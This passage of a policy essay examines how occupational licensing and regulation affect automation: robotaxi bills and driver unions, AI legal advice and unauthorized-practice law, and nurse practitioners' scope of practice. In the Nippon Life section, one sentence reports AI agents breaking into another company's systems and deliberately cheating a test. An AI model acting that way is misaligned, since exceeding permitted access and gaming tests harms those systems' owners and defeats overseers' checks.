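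In Illinois, state representative Kam Buckner introduced a bill for a pilot with a limited number of autonomous cars. The bill was still in the House Rules Committee in mid-November (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Waymo has promised to create hundreds of full-time jobs in the area. The unions, which won ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize last spring, say there are about 100,000 such drivers in the state.

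The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) estimates that each self-driving car replaces about four human jobs. Waymo's ride and fleet figures work out to roughly 125 rides per car each week. At two trips an hour, a human driver would need just over 60 hours to match that, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The union's estimate is plausible if the four jobs are part-time, at about 16 hours a week each, as is the case for many app drivers, and if every robotaxi ride replaces a human-driven one. Some rides will be new, so four is probably near the upper end of the plausible range.

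Washington, D.C., tried hardest to reach a compromise. In November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, revised his robotaxi bill to give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. According to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, the bill would also limit each operator to 200 cars and the whole city to 800, and charge operators 7.5 cents a mile. For the first three years, a quarter of the revenue left after administrative costs would go to retraining drivers. Rogers thought paid rides unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026.

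The bill failed in committee within a week, amid questions about what would happen to the workers (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). It offered workers little money. If all 800 cars drove 60,000 miles a year, the mileage fee would raise $3.6 million, leaving at most $900,000 for retraining. At the SEIU's estimate of four jobs lost per car, that is about $280 a year per job. The right to bargain was worth more to drivers, but it would lose value as robotaxis took over their rides.

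In all four places the law already kept driverless services out, so opponents only had to prevent a change. The law also favored American taxi companies, but Uber was operating by the time legislators acted. Local attitudes alone do not explain which cities allow driverless services, since San Francisco and Los Angeles have strong unions and many politicians who distrust Waymo, yet state agencies could grant permits there under existing rules.

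### Paid monitors and driverless trucks

Minnesota has no state law on self-driving cars, so opponents in Minneapolis tried to pass a city rule. Four council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Monitors would earn at least the minimum wage, and the rule would take effect in October 2027.

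The council passed the ordinance on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey announced his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). He called the ordinance a back-door ban. An override attempt on 15 October won seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, 2026, in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Supporters said they would try again. Neighbouring St. Paul has ordered a study of possible rules, including protections for workers.

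Frey and Waymo had good reason to call the rule a ban. If a monitor earned $16 an hour and the car completed two trips an hour, the monitor would add $8 to the cost of each trip. Waymo would have to pay for both the self-driving equipment and a monitor, while Uber paid only for a driver. Waymo would probably have stayed away, so the rule would have protected existing drivers without creating many monitoring jobs.

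Truck drivers' unions have sought the same kind of rule in other states. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a trained person in self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Having a human on board would eliminate most of the labour savings from a driverless truck, as it would in a taxi.

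Legislators in Minneapolis, California and Colorado were willing to require a human operator, but the mayor or governor blocked them. In New York and Massachusetts, the governors wanted to allow robotaxis, but unions blocked the change. In each case the side trying to change the law lost, so drivers have reason to be hopeful in states where the law still requires a driver, and to worry in states where it does not.

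### Why Uber joined the unions

Uber spent its early years defeating local rules that protected taxi drivers. It is now asking state and city lawmakers, including those in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., to slow down fully driverless services. According to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, Uber wants lawmakers to require any company offering robotaxis to run a "hybrid network" that also uses human drivers. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists have proposed that humans drive at least 85 percent of an operator's rides during a three-year pilot.

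Uber could meet this requirement without changing anything. Robotaxis make up less than 0.5 percent of its trips, so their share could grow thirtyfold before reaching the 15 percent limit. Waymo would have to arrange almost six human-driven rides for every ride in one of its own cars. It could do this by recruiting thousands of drivers or, if the rule's wording allowed, by offering its cars through an app that already has drivers. Uber runs the largest such app, and Waymo already supplies cars through it in Atlanta.

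Uber makes its money by connecting riders with drivers and taking a share of the fare, so it earns nothing when a passenger books a robotaxi in Waymo's own app. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has since put more than $10 billion into buying vehicles and stakes in other companies that make the technology. It therefore wants robotaxis to succeed eventually, as long as passengers book them through Uber.

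Drivers would gain less than Uber from the 85 percent rule. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8 percent of the American market in 2030, so a 15 percent limit would not restrict the industry as a whole before a three-year pilot ended. It would mainly stop any company from running a purely driverless service. That could delay Waymo's entry into New Jersey and preserve some work for a few years, but the rule does not guarantee anyone's pay or set a minimum number of drivers. Human drivers could keep their 85 percent share and still lose work if total rides fell.

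Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, a large service workers' union based in New York, said that pressure from Uber and labour had helped to delay the next stages of the rollout, but that he was not counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive said, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Waymo says hybrid rules are unnecessary because its cars already work alongside human-driven services in several cities.

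The alliance is useful to both sides for now. Uber has lobbyists and money, and the drivers' support makes its case sound less like a request for protection from a competitor. The taxi trade had no such partner in most American cities. But Uber will have strong reason to change sides again once it can obtain enough robotaxis of its own, and drivers will then have to oppose the company most of them depend on for bookings.

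### The safety argument

Both sides also argue about safety, and the evidence on crashes mostly favours Waymo. In July 2026 a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human-driven ones.

In July, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner and well-known sceptic of self-driving cars, reported that Waymos were less safe than the city's taxis and app-booked cars. According to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), the team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws in the analysis. The revised version found 62 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

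The result is more convincing because the researchers had started from the opposite view. But they compared Waymo's cars in other cities with human drivers in New York, where Waymo carries no passengers. New York's snow, double-parked vans and crowds of pedestrians might narrow the gap. Nobody can measure how much until robotaxis drive there in large numbers, and the critics want to prevent that.

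Opponents have better evidence on failures that crash rates do not capture. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company had to suspend service. In Atlanta its cars have repeatedly driven into flooded roads. Federal regulators have investigated incidents near schools in Santa Monica and Austin. Human drivers also make mistakes in floods and around schools, but thousands of cars running the same software can make the same mistake at once, and may block an ambulance's route even if none of them hits anything.

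Robotaxis could also worsen traffic. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Human ride-hailing drivers also drive without passengers between trips, so the figure does not show that robotaxis are worse. But a large fleet will add to congestion if its rides replace bus trips and walking.

None of this makes a strong case for putting a paid monitor in every car. Regulators could deal with floods and power cuts by restricting where and when the cars run, or by requiring more remote staff and a way for the police to move a stopped car. Supporters of the Minneapolis rule said openly that it was also meant to save thousands of driving jobs. Safety objections will probably weaken if the crash record stays good, but the objection about jobs will grow as more robotaxis are deployed.

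### Early evidence on drivers' pay

Drivers say robotaxis are already costing them money. A union in Atlanta told city council members in August 2026 that its members had seen lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo's launch there in June 2025. The union had no systematic data, only drivers' complaints and screenshots of their earnings in a group chat, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*.

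The best available figures come from Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings. It compares five metropolitan areas where robotaxis operate (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with national figures. According to Quartz, the first results show that in the last quarter of 2025 drivers in the five areas completed 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 percent fewer nationwide. The share of their online time spent carrying passengers fell by 2.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent nationwide. Hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, although gross pay per trip rose in most of the five areas.

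About half of the fall in trips per hour was therefore common to all places, and the difference in time spent with passengers is tiny. Robotaxis may have taken a small amount of work from drivers, but a slightly faster rise in the number of drivers in those five places could also explain these numbers.

A later analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, shows better results for drivers. It covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026 and focuses on the platform fee, the part of the rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps. The median fee fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip in the five areas, while it rose by 19 percent nationally. In San Francisco it fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median price riders paid stayed at $16.95. Drivers there earned 16 percent more per quarter.

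One explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up some of their income to keep drivers and riders from leaving as Waymo grew. That fits San Francisco better than the other cities. The fee as a share of the price fell by only 3 percent in Los Angeles, where Waymo competes directly with Uber. It fell by 29 percent in Atlanta, where Uber offers Waymo's cars in its own app and has less reason to compete with them. Local price wars between Uber and Lyft, or changes in the mix of trips, could matter as much as robotaxis.

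Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes. Five cities are a small sample, and Waymo chose them partly because they looked like good markets. Drivers choose whether to use an earnings tracker, so those who do may not be typical. Quarterly earnings also rise when people work more hours. Most important, averages for active drivers leave out drivers who quit because there was too little work. Gridwise is also a business with data to promote, although it has published results that point in both directions.

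A study that followed the same drivers through tax records, as Abraham and colleagues did for ride-hailing, would show who left driving and what they earned afterwards. Such work is slow, and their study of drivers' earnings up to the mid-2010s appeared only in 2024. Most states may have decided whether to admit robotaxis before anyone completes a similar study of their effects.

The Atlanta union wants a ban on robotaxi pickups at the city's airport and a fee of 50 cents to a dollar on every robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and other help for drivers. Charged on all of Waymo's rides at the June 2026 rate, the fee would raise $13 million to $26 million a year. That is $10 to $20 for each of the 1.3 million people who drove passengers as self-employed workers in 2019. Drivers who have lost work would each get much more if the city could identify them and give the money only to them.

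## AI legal services and the ban on practising law without a licence

No regulator had approved chatbots for legal advice when people began asking ChatGPT about their legal problems. Uber entered the taxi trade in much the same way.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies of court filings by people who represent themselves. In both, detection tools flagged AI-generated writing in over 18 percent of the filings, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is rough because these tools make mistakes. It also excludes people who asked a chatbot about a lease or a will and never went to court, who are probably a much larger group.

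### What the ban covers and who enforces it

In New York, practising law includes giving "legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients", but not explaining the law to the public. In 1967, the state's highest court decided that a self-help book on estate law was legal, even though it came with sample forms and advice on filling them in. Another New York court ruled against a paralegal who had used independent judgment to help a client fill in a form, because no lawyer was supervising. The state can enforce the ban through civil suits, criminal charges and contempt of court (Kaplan, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*). In some other states, the state bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers, is often the first to act.

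The ban is much easier to enforce against representing someone in court than against advising them on their case or drafting their contract or will. A judge can refuse to hear an unlicensed representative or accept the papers. The Illinois Supreme Court did this as early as 1841, when it rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. Advice and drafting usually happen in private, so someone has to find out about them and bring a case.

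The ban on practising law without a licence does not stop people who represent themselves from filing documents written by a chatbot. AI can therefore already do much of the advising and drafting for anyone willing to go to court without a lawyer. It cannot replace a lawyer for people who want someone else to speak for them in court, or for companies, which must appear through a lawyer in most American courts.

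The ban was once narrower. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 extended it to every voter. Early restrictions mainly concerned who could represent people in court. In the late nineteenth century, legal work spread into business transactions and paperwork, and lawyers began to face competition from corporations. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* argues that lawyers championed such rules to limit competition. The Illinois court of 1841 gave a different reason, that clients needed protection from the mistakes of "pretenders".

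### LegalZoom and the North Carolina bar

LegalZoom sells wills, company registrations and other legal documents online. Customers answer questions, and software uses the answers to complete a document. According to the ABA Journal, the North Carolina State Bar cleared the company to operate in 2003 but ordered it to stop in 2008. The bar did nothing further to enforce the order. LegalZoom sued in 2011, and the bar countersued. In March 2014 a judge denied LegalZoom's request for a ruling in its favour and partly granted the bar's, according to LawNext (2014).

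State licensing boards had often claimed immunity from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to join forces against a rival. In February 2015, in a case about dentists, the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession has no such immunity unless the state supervises it. The National Law Review (2015) counts LegalZoom's antitrust suit against the State Bar among several cases that followed from the decision. The two sides settled four months after LegalZoom sued.

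In a settlement recorded in the North Carolina Business Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015), both sides agreed that a website does not practise law when its software generates a document from a consumer's answers. In return, LegalZoom had to tell customers that its templates were no substitute for an attorney's advice and have North Carolina lawyers vet its documents. These conditions were to last two years or until the legislature redefined the practice of law, whichever came first. Challenges in other states had ended by the time of the settlement.

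A commentary published by Bloomberg BNA predicted that the settlement, together with a favourable precedent in South Carolina, would probably end all action by state bars against unauthorized practice. The antitrust threat was real, but it deters only regulators run by competing lawyers, not a state attorney general or a private company that sues because a chatbot helped its opponent.

LegalZoom could also afford years of litigation, which most newcomers cannot. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth describes a Tennessee programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals. The state's board for alarm installers decided he needed an installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, and by his account competitors overtook him in that time and the business never got going.

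The North Carolina settlement also fits chatbots poorly. LegalZoom's software fills in prewritten templates, so a lawyer can check each one before any customer uses it. A language model writes a new answer for each user, so nobody can check every answer in advance.

### The order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission's final order, in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

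The order allowed DoNotPay to keep selling its software if it described it accurately, and even to compare it to a lawyer if tests supported the comparison. Under licensing law, by contrast, no test result entitles a program to a licence. The order therefore gives AI companies good reason to say that their products are not lawyers, but little reason to stop those products from answering legal questions.

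### Upsolve and the free-speech defence

Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, has challenged the ban by arguing that legal advice is protected speech. It wants to help people whose creditors have sued them. These debt cases make up about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of debt cases the defendant never responds and loses by default. The state provides a one-page form on which defendants can tick their defences. Some boxes are simple, such as "It is not my debt", but others require defendants to judge whether the creditor failed to "mitigate damages" or whether the time limit for suing has passed.

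Upsolve planned to train nonlawyers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to give defendants free advice on which boxes to tick. They would follow a 12-page guide. Both sides agreed that this would be unauthorized practice of law. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that advocates for low-income consumers disagreed about the case. Legal aid organizations supported the state, while the NAACP, a civil rights group, supported Upsolve.

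Upsolve sued in January 2022, before giving any advice, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the ban against it. The Second Circuit lifted that protection in September 2025 in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. The court accepted that the ban restricts speech, since a person breaks it only by communicating advice. When a law targets what people say, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. For other restrictions on speech, the government needs only an important interest and a law that does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The court applied this easier test, intermediate scrutiny, because the ban treats advice to creditors and debtors alike, whatever the adviser recommends.

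In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test and dismissed the case. He considered the ban narrow because it covers only advice to a particular person about that person's own legal problem. Upsolve could still post its entire training guide online, including the instructions on when to tick each box. Upsolve had also argued that its advisers would be reliable, but Kaplan thought this was irrelevant because the state had to justify the ban for organized advice to people facing lawsuits in general, and did not have to show that Upsolve itself would do harm. He accepted that New York could have required less training, but left that choice to the legislature.

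On this reasoning, an AI company would gain nothing by proving that its chatbot ticks the right boxes more often than lawyers do, because the risk from unlicensed advisers in general would still justify the ban. The comparison with publishing does not clearly help the company either. If the company loaded Upsolve's guide into a chatbot, the chatbot would prompt the user for details of their debt and then recommend particular boxes, which looks much more like advice to a client than a pamphlet.

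The US Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The case is back at the Second Circuit because Upsolve has appealed Kaplan's dismissal. Shapiro and Burrus, supporting Upsolve in *Amicus Brief*, argue that the state must produce evidence that such advice harms people. This is the part of the case that matters most for AI, because if the judges agree, evidence about the accuracy of AI advice could count in later challenges. If they disagree, the ban can stand in New York without anyone measuring whether it protects clients.

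### Other tests of the free-speech defence

Michael Jones, the drone photographer North Carolina told to stop offering aerial maps without a surveyor's licence, also argued that his work was speech. In May 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the ruling against him, Fortune (2024) reported. The court saw the licensing requirement as a rule about professional work that affected speech only incidentally. On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and a similar case about maps drawn from publicly available images. In May, Jones's side asked the Court to reconsider, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

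The two appeals courts disagreed about what counts as speech, but both left the licence requirement in place. Their disagreement matters for legal drafting because a court that follows the Fourth Circuit might treat a contract written by AI as a professional product, like a map with measurements. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether writing court papers for someone else is speech or conduct.

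Jones's request relied on *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026. By eight votes to one, the Court sided with a counsellor whom Colorado had barred from trying to change young clients' sexual orientation or gender identity. It held that professionals have much the same free-speech rights as everyone else, and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment. That should make it harder for states to argue that legal advice is merely conduct. But the Court also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, not dictated a professional's point of view. Unlike Colorado's law, which let counsellors express one view and forbade the other, the ban on unlicensed practice applies regardless of viewpoint.

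Challengers have had some success. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit found that a licensing law failed even the easier test. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to keep seeing clients online in places where she had no licence, lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The Washington case is on appeal. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) reports that her lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, consider it unconstitutional to require a licence for any occupation whose work is speech, including law.

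A victory for Brokamp would create a serious conflict between courts and give the Supreme Court a reason to take up the issue. Even then, an AI company would need a further argument, because these challengers are people or groups of people who want to speak for themselves. It would have to claim that a model's answers are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. That would be awkward for a company that, like OpenAI, also says its model merely predicts words.

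### Nippon Life against OpenAI

OpenAI made that argument in a lawsuit in Chicago, one of the first over whether a chatbot's maker is practising law. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and signed away her right to pursue it. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, alleges that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslit", and that the chatbot agreed she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

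Dela Torre then filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court turned her down, she used ChatGPT to start a new lawsuit against Nippon. Kalish counts more than 60 filings in the two cases, which include one invented citation.

Nippon Life's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending in October.

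Much of the argument is about intent. OpenAI says ChatGPT generates text by predicting words and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to induce anyone to break a contract. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for it as a manufacturer is for a product. Nippon also quotes OpenAI's report on a security incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and had acted deliberately to cheat a test.

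The dispute over intent bears mainly on the claims about the settlement and the abuse of process, and does not resolve whether a company that supplies individual legal advice on a large scale is practising law. Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover their helpers. But Nippon sued under Illinois's older statute, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which seems a better fit. OpenAI could therefore win for reasons that would not protect it in a later case.

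A ruling for Nippon could matter more than anything the state bars have done. Licensing authorities have limited staff, and the people a chatbot helps seldom complain, but those people's opponents have the money and a motive to sue. If insurers, landlords and debt collectors could sue whenever a chatbot helped the other side, AI companies might restrict legal answers for everyone. The law would then protect the opponents of people without lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with its stated purpose of protecting clients.

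### Utah, Arizona and England

Some places have changed their rules instead of leaving the matter to lawsuits. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets approved firms operate under relaxed rules while a regulator monitors them. Firms with non-lawyer owners could apply, as could services that gave advice through software or people without a law licence. The court later narrowed the scheme, and many participants left. Companies that build a business on a sandbox's temporary permission risk losing that permission if the regulator changes its mind.

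In 2021 Arizona permanently abolished the rule that only lawyers may own law firms, and by 2025 it had licensed more than 100 firms with outside owners, including the legal arm of the accounting company KPMG. Outside investors can pay for AI software that a partnership of lawyers might not want to finance. The licence lets non-lawyers share in the profits, but the firm still needs lawyers for the work reserved to them.

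English law reserves much less work for licensed practitioners. Anyone, including a company with a chatbot, may give legal advice for pay. Only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in the higher courts, need authorization. Garfield, an AI service that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, needed authorization because it takes cases through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English lawyers, authorized it as a law firm in 2025. The software may not suggest case law, and clients must approve each step before it acts. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

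| | What changed | Who answers for the work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Approved firms may use non-lawyers or software to give advice | The approved firm, under the regulator's supervision | Permission can be narrowed or withdrawn |
| Arizona | Non-lawyers may own law firms | The firm and its lawyers | Reserved work still needs a lawyer |
| England | An AI service may operate as a law firm | The firm and its named solicitors | Small debt claims only, in Garfield's case |

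Garfield is the closest of these to a machine that does a lawyer's work, and its authorization shows that a regulator can approve such a service without licensing the machine. In principle, a few solicitors can take responsibility for thousands of claims. The contrast with New York is a little odd, because an English business can use AI to sue over a small debt, but a New York pastor may not tell a person facing such a suit which box to tick. The pastor could do so in England, where anyone may give legal advice.

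### New rules for chatbots and for lawyers

American legislators have moved in the other direction. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, a New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. This is much narrower than a ban on giving advice. A chatbot that tells users it is not a lawyer and then explains how to fight an eviction might well comply. The right to sue could have more effect, because enforcement would no longer depend on officials.

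An opinion piece summarized in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes regulating the organizations that build and deploy algorithms, rather than licensing the algorithms themselves. These organizations would have to test how accurate the algorithms are, disclose their limits, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. This would address the main weakness of the present ban, which applies regardless of how good the advice is. But complying would cost money, which large AI companies could afford more easily than a nonprofit like Upsolve.

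California's Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates lawyers' own use of AI. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers may use AI to assist them but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must take reasonable steps to check its output and may not enter confidential information into an AI system. They also may not file a document containing a citation they have not personally verified.

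The law firm Holland & Knight reads this last duty as covering every citation in a court filing, whether it came from AI, a paralegal or a junior lawyer. If so, the rule gives a senior lawyer no reason to prefer human help, since someone has to verify the citations either way, and the AI draft is faster and cheaper. The law restricts careless use of AI but confirms that lawyers may use it for research and drafting, which is much of what they pay junior staff to do.

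Allensworth expects regulators to eventually accept that much of the work now reserved for lawyers does not require a lawyer. She also thinks that failing to use AI tools will soon count as malpractice. Lawyers would then have a professional duty to use tools that replace some of their staff.

### Why the ban does not protect everyone in a law firm

The ban restricts who may sell legal services to the public, but not how lawyers produce them, and it has no staffing requirement like the two-person crew rule for freight trains. A licensed lawyer can have a contract drafted by a junior lawyer, a paralegal or an AI model, and is legally responsible for the document in each case.

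Paralegals are the most exposed to AI. The New York paralegal broke the law by filling in a form without supervision, though she could have legally done the same thing for a lawyer. Because the ban keeps paralegals from selling their services directly to the public, they depend on lawyers for work, and lawyers can now give much of it to software. The ban also stops paralegals who lose their jobs from using AI to sell cheap legal advice on their own, even though that might be a good business.

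A licence protects junior lawyers from unlicensed competitors, but it doesn't stop their own firms from using AI to do their work. Suppose a case takes 10 hours of a senior lawyer's time and 50 hours of junior and paralegal work, and AI cuts the 50 hours to 10. The firm would need five times as many cases to keep its junior staff equally busy, and those cases would take five times as many senior hours, because someone experienced must still make the decisions and sign the papers. Lower prices might attract the extra clients, but the firm could not serve them without more senior lawyers. A sign-off requirement can therefore make the loss of support jobs worse by limiting how much the business can grow. Junior lawyers, unlike paralegals, are allowed to sign, so they can escape this if firms let them take responsibility for cases earlier.

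Hiring data do not yet show a collapse in jobs for new lawyers. The National Association for Law Placement, which tracks American law graduates, found that more than 93 percent of the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. But this figure does not cover paralegals, and because large firms choose many of their recruits up to two years in advance, it reflects decisions made when AI was much weaker.

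The early job cuts at law firms attributed to AI have affected people without law licences. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Clifford Chance, one of the largest London-based law firms, was cutting about a tenth of its business services staff in the city, in departments such as finance and human resources, partly because of AI. The firm was also moving work to cheaper offices abroad. One firm is weak evidence for a whole profession, but the pattern is what one would expect if licence holders decide which jobs to automate.

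Replacing junior lawyers with AI could eventually hurt the profession. Rinehart cites research showing that lawyers' advantage in court comes more from their skill with procedures and institutions than from abstract legal knowledge. Law schools and bar examinations mainly test that knowledge, and people usually learn the rest by doing routine work for senior colleagues. If firms give that work to AI and hire fewer beginners, clients will have fewer experienced lawyers to choose from in ten or fifteen years. Established lawyers could then charge more for their signatures, if the law still requires them.

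## Earlier substitutes for doctors: nurse practitioners and a sedation machine

Doctors have faced cheaper substitutes since the 1960s. Nurse practitioners have spent sixty years persuading states to let them diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision, and a little over half the states now do. Johnson & Johnson launched Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for routine examinations, in 2014 and withdrew it in 2016.

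### From one Colorado programme to 27 states

The nurse Loretta Ford and the paediatrician Henry Silver started the first nurse practitioner programme at the University of Colorado in 1965. A state agency had refused them a grant, so the medical school gave them $7,000. Some of the early hostility came from nursing faculty, who resisted the programme because of its medical content and ostracized both founders, according to CU Anschutz, the university's medical campus. In 1971 the federal health secretary, Elliot Richardson, formally recommended a wider role for nurses, according to a Department of War profile of Ford.

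The first nurse practitioner students trained for three to four months. Nurse practitioners now need a graduate degree on top of a nursing degree, so the profession has built its own barrier to entry. The United States had about 376,000 nurse practitioners in January 2026, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners*.

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) sorts states into three groups in *State Practice Environment* (2026). In "full practice" states, nurse practitioners answer only to the state board of nursing. "Reduced practice" states require a career-long agreement with another health professional or limit where nurse practitioners can do some of their work. "Restricted practice" states require career-long supervision.

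Twenty-six states gave nurse practitioners full practice authority in April 2022, according to Route Fifty's *More Than Half of States Provide Patients Full and Direct Access* (2022). *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) lists 27 for July 2026. A Wisconsin law that took effect in September presumably brings the total to 28, although the Wisconsin Nurses Association called Wisconsin the 29th, so it must count differently.

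That is slow progress, though supporters such as Phillips (2026) describe the momentum as accelerating. Phillips's *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* found that 23 states changed their rules for advanced practice nurses in 2025, but many of the changes were minor. Arkansas let these nurses order diabetic shoes, for example, and several states let them sign death certificates.

### How states loosened the rules

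Wisconsin's law followed more than ten years of attempts (Civic Media, *Advanced Practice Registered Nurse Modernization Act signed into state law*, 2025). Governor Tony Evers vetoed versions in 2022 and 2024, then signed one in August 2025 that gave doctors much of what they wanted. Before practicing independently, a nurse must work 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a doctor or dentist available, which takes about four years full-time in total (Reynolds, *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, 2026). The law also limits independent pain treatment and bars job titles that might make patients think a nurse is a doctor. After these concessions, the state medical society dropped its opposition and became neutral.

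Many other states require a similar period before independence, from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas. Nine states reported to Phillips that nurses had trouble completing it, most often because supervisors were scarce or charged high fees. Some doctors therefore earn money from the rule that holds back their competitors, which gives them another reason to defend it.

New Jersey moved faster because of an emergency. In 2020 it suspended its requirement that nurse practitioners have an agreement with a doctor, and the suspension lasted nearly six years. When it was about to end in 2026, nurses who had been working independently had to find a doctor willing to sign an agreement. In March the state made independence permanent for some experienced nurses in primary and behavioural care (State of New Jersey, 2026). They need 5,000 hours of experience and may not do elective cosmetic work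 (Livanos, 2026, *APRN Legislative Updates*).

Livanos works for the national council of nursing boards, which favours full practice. She cites a review of disciplinary records in 27 states that found no rise in cases against advanced practice nurses while the pandemic waivers were in force. This is mildly reassuring, but most poor care never reaches a disciplinary board.

The federal government has pushed in the same direction. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, preempted state law by letting nurse practitioners work unsupervised in its own facilities. A newer $50 billion programme for rural health gives states better scores if they have full practice or promise to enact it. New Jersey and Tennessee made that promise, and New Jersey could lose money if it has not kept it by the end of 2027. Its March law covers only certain nurses,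 so it may not fulfil the promise.

States with strict rules also risk losing staff. Farhat's *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training* (2026) reports that such rules prompt many advanced practice nurses to cross state lines.

Opponents of full practice sometimes introduce bills of their own. In 2026, while Missouri nurses sought independence, a senator proposed requiring a doctor to stay actively involved with each patient whenever another professional did work that counts as medicine. The bill had not received a hearing when Livanos last reported on it. A Utah bill would have required 6,000 hours of nursing experience to become a nurse practitioner. Legislators cut this to 2,000 hours and then removed the requirement.

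Full independence under state law does not guarantee nurse practitioners an income independent of doctors. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for nurse practitioners' services only when they collaborate with a doctor, and Reynolds reports that lawyers are unsure whether Wisconsin's newly independent nurses will qualify. Hospitals and clinics may also keep requiring the nurse practitioners they employ to have an agreement with a doctor. Phillips found that in most states insurers pay nurse practitioners 75 to 85 percent of what doctors receive for the same service.

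### Doctors, hospitals and political money

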